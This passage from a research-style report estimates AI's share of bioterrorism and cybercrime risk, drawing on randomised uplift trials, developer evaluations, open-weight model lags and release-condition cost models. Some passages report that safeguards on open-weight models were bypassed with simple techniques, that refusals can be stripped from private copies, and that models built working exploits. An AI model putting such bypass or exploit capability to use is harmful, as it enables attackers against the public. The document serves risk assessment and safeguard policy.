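The other is how much the AI helps. If AI raised the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates by one percentage point instead of ten, and changed nothing else, the share would be 16%. The 86% is therefore the share for a hypothetical AI system that passes a demanding test. The best evidence on whether any real system passes it comes from laboratory trials with volunteers.

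AI's share of the risk also depends on whether we count epidemics or deaths. In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises only to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths rises to 52,000 a year. In this scenario, 88% of the epidemics and 96% of the deaths are attributable to AI.

### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six experts on biological threats and five superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to estimate the same parameters. They first read a draft of his reasoning, then gave a range for each parameter. They could also give a final estimate that differed from the product of the parameters, and revise it after reading a summary of the others' answers.

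| | Without AI | With AI | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 86% |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 83% |
| The six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 67% |

The probabilities are annual, and the reviewers' figures are medians. The 90% intervals for all 11 reviewers were 0.01% to 1% without AI and 0.1% to 3.3% with it.

These medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had already seen his numbers, which probably drew their answers closer to his. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. A larger survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is a better check because its participants had not seen his estimates. On the most similar questions, their answers rose from about 0.3% to about 2%, which puts AI's share of the risk at 85%.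 Those answers may include laboratory accidents, which Righetti left out.

The experts' estimates of deaths imply a much smaller share for AI. Their median rose from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths a year, which would make AI responsible for only 29% of the deaths. This figure is somewhat unreliable because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other, and with six experts, one or two unusual answers can change the result a lot.

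The reviewers' comments explain some of the disagreement. One reviewer didn't think AI could solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought AI would have a stronger effect than most people expect. Three thought it too speculative to assume that more people would try. Several doubted that operational success was a useful parameter, because it is hard to separate from success in the laboratory.

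### A share of which risk?

The 86% AI share applies only to epidemics caused by lone attackers, not to all biological risk. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because AI could make the most difference to them. AI has less room to help states and moderately capable groups, which are more likely to succeed without it. States can already make such viruses, and he cites an assessment that gives moderately capable groups a 40% to 50% chance of success, compared with at most 5% for novices.

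Rough estimates exist for some of the other sources of risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic. They assume that the United States does a quarter of this research, which implies a worldwide chance of 0.008% to 0.4% a year.

For states, they count 18 cases of use or possible use of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000. One outbreak after a Japanese attack on China killed an estimated 30,000 people. From this history they estimate a 10% annual chance of a state attack that kills tens to thousands, and a 1% chance of one that kills thousands to tens of thousands. These estimates may be too high now, because most of the cases predate the treaty banning biological weapons, and the states responsible have since ended their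 programmes.

Natural outbreaks are the largest source of pandemic risk. As a reference point, Righetti told his reviewers that a pandemic like the 2009 swine flu, with 100,000 deaths, has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, and one like COVID-19, with 30 million deaths, has a 1% chance.

Adding these sources one at a time reduces AI's share:

| Risks included in the total | Annual chance | Share added by AI |
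|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | 1.05% | 86% |
| Lone attackers and laboratory accidents | 1.06% to 1.45% | 62% to 85% |
| The above and large state attacks | 2.06% to 2.45% | 37% to 44% |
| The above and natural pandemics | 7.06% to 7.45% | 12% to 13% |

This comparison is rough. The sources define a large event differently, and a state attack that kills 10,000 people might not involve a contagious disease. The table leaves out organised groups because there is no comparable estimate for them. It also assumes that AI adds nothing to the other risks, which is probably wrong. Specialised AI tools for designing proteins and viruses may help skilled scientists in a state programme more than a chatbot helps a novice. But AI could also speed up vaccine development and reduce deaths from every source.

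AI's share falls further if we count deaths. A 1% annual chance of a natural pandemic that kills 30 million people averages out to 300,000 deaths a year. The 12,000 deaths that AI adds in Righetti's medians are about 4% of the combined total. Because the pandemic figure is an average, it is fairer to use averages for lone attackers too, which raises AI's share to about 14%.

Which risks to include in the total depends on the decision. A company considering a filter against bioterrorists can reasonably leave out natural pandemics, since no chatbot filter would stop them, but a government choosing between filters and vaccine research should include them. Quoting only the percentage of risk covered can make the same safeguard look essential or trivial. One that prevented half of the risk AI adds would cover 43% of the risk from lone attackers, or about 6% of the widest total, but in both cases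 it would lower the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.45 percentage points.

### Should anyone put numbers on terrorism?

Some researchers think estimates like these do more harm than good. Righetti, who reviews the dispute, cites a paper by Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox on how this kind of risk assessment can mislead terrorism analysts. The difficulty is partly that terrorists, unlike faulty equipment, can switch to another route when one is well guarded, and partly that the estimate itself may change what defenders do.

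Nobody can check these estimates, either. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, pointed out that comparing forecasts of very rare events with the past reveals little about their accuracy. Even similar methods can produce very different results, as happened when Matthew Bunn and John Mueller each estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism, and again with two estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents.

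Multiplying guesses can also make an estimate worse. One of Righetti's reviewers wrote that the process seemed to compound any errors, and that they lost track of what they thought as they worked through it. The reviewers' ranges covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a factor of a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of a thousand for deaths. Quoting only the "1.05%" figure would make the estimate seem much more certain than it is.

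Defenders of numerical estimates reply that companies and governments have to decide on safeguards anyway, and that describing the risk in words hides the uncertainty without reducing it. Two experts can agree that an attack is "unlikely" when one means 1 in 50 and the other means 1 in 5,000. Even a numerical forecast is of little use if the event is vaguely defined. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Tin and colleagues' database averages 18 such events a year, so the forecast was either far too low or too high, depending on how serious an event had to be to count.

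As a compromise, many researchers on both sides would accept simple calculations with wide ranges and a written explanation of the reasoning. Righetti tries to provide this, and he published his model as an online calculator so that people can enter their own assumptions.

The critics are right about the absolute risk. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the baseline is 0.15% a year and not 0.01% or 1%. Numbers are easier to justify for comparing two situations, because many of the errors cancel, and for finding out which assumption matters. In this calculation, the AI share depends much more on how many novices AI can help than on how many people want to cause an epidemic. Researchers can test the first in a laboratory, while the second may never be measurable. Publishing the arithmetic also lets other people find mistakes in it, such as the thirtyfold error in the rate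 of plots against presidents.

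## What do controlled trials show about AI help in biology?

In a randomised trial, researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose which of them can use an AI model, and set everyone the same task. The groups then differ in skill and patience only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger, so a big difference in results probably comes from the AI. Simply comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't gives the wrong answer if one group was more skilled to begin with.

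Trials help estimate the attributable share in the coverage chain. They measure how much AI raises the chance that an attempt will succeed, a number Righetti had to assume in his estimate of bioterrorism risk. They don't measure how much misuse involves one company's models or what people do after a filter stops them.

The best-known early trials tested only planning and involved no laboratory work. In 2024, RAND had small teams plan biological attacks with and without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave written tasks about creating a biological threat to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy and the students' 0.25 points higher, but both differences were small enough to be chance.

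### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more realistic trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology, so that safeguards would not limit the help being measured.

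Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials they needed. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search engines, and only four of the 76 later reported using AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did so.

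*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
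| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced each of them. The difference in growing cells comes closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at that task, a significant difference. About the same number in each group (13 and 12) attended too few sessions to be included, so leaving them out is less likely to have biased the comparison. The AI group also finished growing cells about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts.

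The AI group also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. So AI seems to have helped people get started and keep going, though this is of little use to an attacker who still fails at the end.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

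Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is very imprecise. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

The researchers expected the tasks to be much easier than they were. They assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that roughly doubled success, to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise of more than ten percentage points, to about 17%.

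To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the chance that AI helps at all at about 86%. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 times (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves somewhat less trust than a test registered in advance. But it uses far more of the data, and they got similar combined estimates from other versions of the model.

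These ratios give a rough idea of the attributable share. Suppose that every novice attacker used a mid-2025 model without safeguards, and that AI changed only their chance of success in the laboratory. A ratio of 1.32 would then mean that 24% of the harm from novices was attributable to AI, and a ratio of 2.35 would mean that 57% was. A ratio at the bottom of the interval would mean that AI reduced the harm. The trial is good evidence against a share of 80% or 90% for those models, but its results are consistent with both zero and one half.

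The same gain from AI accounts for a smaller share of successes when more people in the internet group succeed without it. If AI adds ten percentage points to a 1% success rate, it accounts for 91% of successes, but if it adds ten points to a 6.6% rate, it accounts for 60%.

### Why the models helped so little

Biologists often attribute results like these to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns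 against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

A later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggests that the models were often at fault (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). It concentrates on assembling DNA, the one task at which the AI group did worse. Sixty people in that group requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made it look as if most people had known what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

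But many of the 56 had asked for several options, and only some of those options were correct. The analysts checked what people had used in their final attempt and found that only 29 had a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, rather than the 21% calculated from all 56.

The 41% may be too optimistic for everyone else, since people who found a workable plan were probably more careful than average. If it did apply to all 60, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group compared with 18% of the internet group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect that new trials could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better advice on one task doesn't show how many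 more people would complete all three.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. Over the eight weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it had.

### What forecasters made of the result

Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual rate.

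| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists made the largest errors, greatly overestimating how many beginners could do the work, although the comparison is noisy because there were only 17 of them. Yet the ratio between their two median estimates is the closest to the result, and almost the same as the 1.32 from the combined analysis. Because the attributable share depends on the ratio, a group can badly misjudge how hard a task is and still be useful for estimating what AI adds.

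Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. To count, it had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty didn't change their forecast, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

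This is a small change for people who had just learned that AI helped far less than they expected. It makes sense if they thought the models of 2028 would be much better than those of 2025. But they didn't expect quick progress in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did. Given this fivefold difference in success rates, their median outbreak forecast slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

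If the risk were proportional to novices' skill, it would have risen five-fold. One explanation is that much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists rather than from novices. Suppose these other sources account for 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% and novices account for 0.1. A five-fold gain in novices' skill would then raise the total to 0.7%, as the forecasters estimated. The same split implies a risk of 1.2% if half of the novices succeeded, and the forecasters' median for that case was 1.3%.

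On this reading, AI would account for 80% of the risk from novices but 57% of the risk from all human-caused outbreaks. Putting a trial's ratio into the formula for the attributable share gives AI's share of the risk from people like the trial's participants, not its share of the total risk.

The forecasters may have had other reasons. Some may have assumed that most people in 2028 would be using models with safeguards, which the trial's models lacked. They are less likely to have dismissed the tasks as unrealistic, because most thought that success in the trial would correlate strongly with the ability to make an influenza virus. The two-fold figure is also only an opinion about a hypothetical result. Forecasts of the outbreak risk varied widely, with a quarter of the answers in the first survey below 0.005% and a quarter above 1%.

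### Tasks on a computer

AI helped novices much more when they could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience problems from eight sets of test questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

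Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often scored higher still, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 were weak, though it doesn't measure how much harm they prevented.

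The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten participants did many of the tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and the other 47 mostly did one task each. In one test, everyone received a published paper that contained much of what they needed, and the AI group scored slightly lower than the group without AI. AI may therefore add little for people who have already found the right source.

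Both studies used models of about the same generation, but the ratio was about 3.5 on a computer and 1.4 in a laboratory. The two ratios measure different things, and the second is uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that an analyst who estimates uplift from test questions alone will probably exaggerate it.

### Trials by developers, and newer models

Much of the evidence about newer models comes from their developers, who mostly test people's ability to write plans. Before the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, and 12 also had a version of the model trained not to refuse. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible flaws, any one of which would make it fail.

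The people with the model did significantly better than those without it, but their procedures still had 4.3 critical failures on average. The best had two, so none would have worked. A ratio of average scores would show clear uplift even though neither group produced a working procedure. The comparison between models is also unreliable. People using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical failures on average and those using the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task instead of three.

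Other developer exercises have no comparison group. In a September 2026 exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that graders couldn't reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of specialists. This suggests the model made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked, though a group without the model might have shown that the task needed little expertise. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

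*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar results from Anthropic's tests of its next model. In one task, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. But no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

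People's estimates of what they could have done without AI can't replace a comparison group, though skilled biologists may make better estimates than beginners. The internet group in the Active Site trial thought that AI would make a big difference, but the results don't support this.

Anthropic has concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. That may well be right, and a developer has good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. But a written plan is only part of an attack, so these results are weak evidence of how large the attributable share is.

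### From volunteers to attackers

Trials rarely include real attackers, the people who matter most. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials in biology and other subjects. The researchers said that nobody can recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and limits are different.

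This error could go in either direction. Participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, so the trial's success rates are probably too high. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, recruit helpers, and become much better at using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought that beginners who gained little from a model at first might succeed with it after six months of learning to use AI. In the trial, though, the participants who used AI most were not noticeably more successful than the rest.

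A small average gain can also hide a large gain for a few people, who may be enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, AI might do nothing for 95 novices out of 100 and make the other five highly capable. The researchers looked for groups that benefited more than others, such as people with more experience of AI, and found none. They could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

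The tasks are also safer substitutes for the work of making a weapon. The virus in the trial is easier to make than influenza and can't reproduce on its own. The researchers simplified some steps and tested them separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. Each trial can follow only one route to a weapon, so finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift on other routes.

Models change faster than researchers can test them. Righetti, a senior author of both the trial and the bioterrorism estimate, describes the trial's lessons in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the newest model in it was six months old. A single model can also change during a trial. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that,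 while a team was designing its study, an update made the model refuse more requests. If that happened unnoticed partway through a trial, participants in different months would be using slightly different versions of the model.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers affordable. He accepts that some models would be available for months before a trial showed they were dangerous. The delay is tolerable if the developer can strengthen the safeguards later, but not if it has published the weights.

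Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers expected to leave the other three unpublished for commercial or security reasons. If studies that find large uplift are more likely to stay secret, the public record will make AI look less dangerous than it is.

Even a perfect trial would measure only people's ability, not how many would attempt an attack or whether AI would change that number. Suppose a trial finds that AI doubles the chance of success. Half of the harm from these attacks is then attributable to AI if it has no effect on how many people try, and three quarters if it also doubles that number.

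## How much AI-assisted harm passes through systems that a developer controls?

A developer's filters, refusals and account bans apply only to the models it hosts, so they can affect only the harm that passes through those models. A rule binding every company that hosts a model would cover much more, but it would still miss harm done with open-weight models. The amount missed would depend on how capable those models are and how many criminals choose them.

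### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators usually measure the gap in months, by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from that February. On a longer test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

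The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model was close to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. Two months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

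| Open-weight model | What the evaluators compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

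A lag measured in months can hide a large gap in ability if closed models have just improved quickly, as they did in April 2026. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. But in one of its ten attempts at the network attack, Kimi K3 completed every step, which no model had done before April. The simulated network has no defenders and a deliberate way in, so a success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

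The gap then narrowed again. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had refused to release widely in April. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust Z.ai. But Z.ai's own delay also suggests that the model is good at hacking, as does CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

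Blanco's figures suggest that Kimi K3's zero out of 41 doesn't carry over to GLM-5.3. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites that result as a reason to doubt a warning it quotes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models this capable would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

There is less recent evidence for biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an August 2025 test of the practical knowledge needed to fix failed experiments. OpenAI's open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Judging by that test, a would-be attacker refused by a hosted chatbot would have lost almost nothing by switching to an open-weight model. However, written tests tend to exaggerate how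 much AI helps in a laboratory, so both kinds of model may have offered little help.

### Do safeguards on open-weight models count?

Z.ai trains its models to refuse some requests, and this training comes with the weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated bad intention. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted all of the offensive tasks in the joint evaluation despite its safeguards.

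These results matter less than they seem to, because a person who runs the model privately can remove the refusals altogether. The developer also can't repair a weakness later in copies that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can apply a fix for every user at once, while people who have downloaded weights may never install an update.

Safeguards can still reach some use of open-weight models. The largest models need expensive hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which few amateurs have at home. Many people therefore use these models through a hosting company, which could filter requests if it chose to or if a law required it. Sites that distribute weights can also take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. So the harm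 that no safeguard can reach probably comes mostly from people with the money and skill to run their own copy.

### Who uses them?

Ordinary customers are moving to open-weight models, mainly to save money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions evidence that American companies are shifting work to Chinese models, and one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted programming costs about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek. Open-weight models are also cheaper for hacking. UK AISI calculates that, at the developers' listed prices, one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where open models' market share changed with their relative price and ability.

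If criminals respond to price and quality like other customers, their use of open-weight models should be rising too, but nobody has measured it. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues found that members mostly used mainstream chatbots, though its threads predate the models in the table. Blanco cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published its weights.

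Lambert's observation is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, and he uses it to argue against banning open models. But we can infer little from it about how many criminals were using GLM-5.3. A month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have someone investigate it. The developer of a hosted model also has a record of every request a criminal makes, while no one except the criminal has a record of requests to a private copy. Public cases of AI misuse will therefore mostly involve hosted models, even if most misuse involves private copies.

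### Why a count of banned accounts isn't enough

The same problem affects the reports that AI companies publish about misuse. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since it began publishing such reports in February 2024. These reports are useful for learning what criminals try to do with chatbots, but they don't show what share of AI-assisted harm passes through a company's systems, because they count the cases the company disrupted and not the total.

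Suppose a company bans 1,000 criminals in a year. If 2,000 criminals used its models and 10,000 used AI of any kind, then 20% of the criminals who used AI used the company's models, and the company caught half of those. If instead 50,000 used its models and 60,000 used AI of any kind, then 83% used the company's models, and it caught 2% of those. The company would report 1,000 bans in both cases. If it bans 2,000 people the following year, misuse may have doubled, or its detection may have improved.

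Even the numerator is uncertain, since one person can open many accounts and a banned account may never have caused any harm. A company could estimate how much misuse it overlooks by reviewing a random sample of conversations, although serious misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be very large. Evidence of what criminals use elsewhere has to come from outside AI companies. For example, police could record which AI tools they find on computers seized from fraudsters. A few hundred such records would be better evidence of reach than a count of bans, however large, though they would cover only criminals who got caught.

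### Putting a price on each release condition

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate how much cyber harm a model would add under different release conditions. They aim to turn AI companies' differently worded safety thresholds into a common one that outsiders could audit. They calculate the harm a model would add if anyone could use it through the developer's servers, then multiply it by an exposure factor, which is 1 for that kind of public access and higher or lower for other conditions.

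One estimate starts from the $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues give for all cybercrime and divides it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, it assumes a number of extra attempts caused by AI and a success rate for them. For password phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of the extra 16 million succeed and each success costs $10,000, AI adds $19.2 billion in harm. Across all ten kinds, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. Total harm would then be $567.9 billion, of which 12% would be attributable to AI.

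| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The table gives a range where the factor depends on the attacker. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting keeps out nearly all amateurs, who rarely pass identity checks, but works less well against states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

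They then ask how low exposure would have to be to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. Dividing 1 by 67.9 gives about 1.5%, so safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access.

These figures are illustrative. Apart from the $500 billion total for cybercrime, the main inputs are the researchers' own guesses, which they call "author-calibrated priors", and they warn against using them for decisions about releasing a model. They chose the baseline figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. No audit or experiment supports the exposure factors. Even if every guess were right, the target would fall from 7.4% of public exposure to 0.7% as the total for cybercrime rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

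The estimate of $67.9 billion in added harm depends heavily on which success rates are used and which attempts they apply to. It applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, so existing criminals become no better at what they already do. Applying the same rates to their attempts as well, for the six kinds of attack where AI raises the rate, would increase the added harm to about $164 billion. For AI-assisted attacks on large companies, the total uses a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Multiplying the researchers' probabilities for each stage of an attack gives 8.4%, which would lower the total to about $52 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold discrepancy but don't resolve it.

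The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms, where the researchers think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders offset half of that share, $43.1 billion would remain, or $18.25 billion if they offset all of it.

The $1 billion limit is harder to defend than the estimate. The California law applies it to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is the total for millions of mostly small crimes over a year. The researchers say they use the limit only as an order of magnitude. But it isn't clear why the threshold for unacceptable harm should be the same for a year of extra phishing losses as for one catastrophe, and the 1.5% target depends on that choice.

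The safest conclusion Anterola and colleagues reach is that public access without safeguards would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. Their guesses would have to be too high by a factor of 68 to reverse it, or by a factor of 14 if cybercrime costs only $100 billion. Their conclusion about vetted users is much less certain because it depends on exposure factors that nobody has measured. They list what an auditor would need to know, including how often impostors pass identity checks, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how well the company protects its model weights from theft.

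An exposure factor also doesn't account for other available models. Moving from public access to vetted users lowers the added harm in the table by $67.6 billion, but it would prevent that much harm only if criminals had no other model to use. By the same method, a model that can't complete The Last Ones still adds $49.9 billion a year. If criminals can already get such a model, withholding one like Mythos Preview prevents at most the remaining $18 billion.

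### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic changed the release conditions for its most capable models twice in 2026. In April, it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before criminals had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safety filters.

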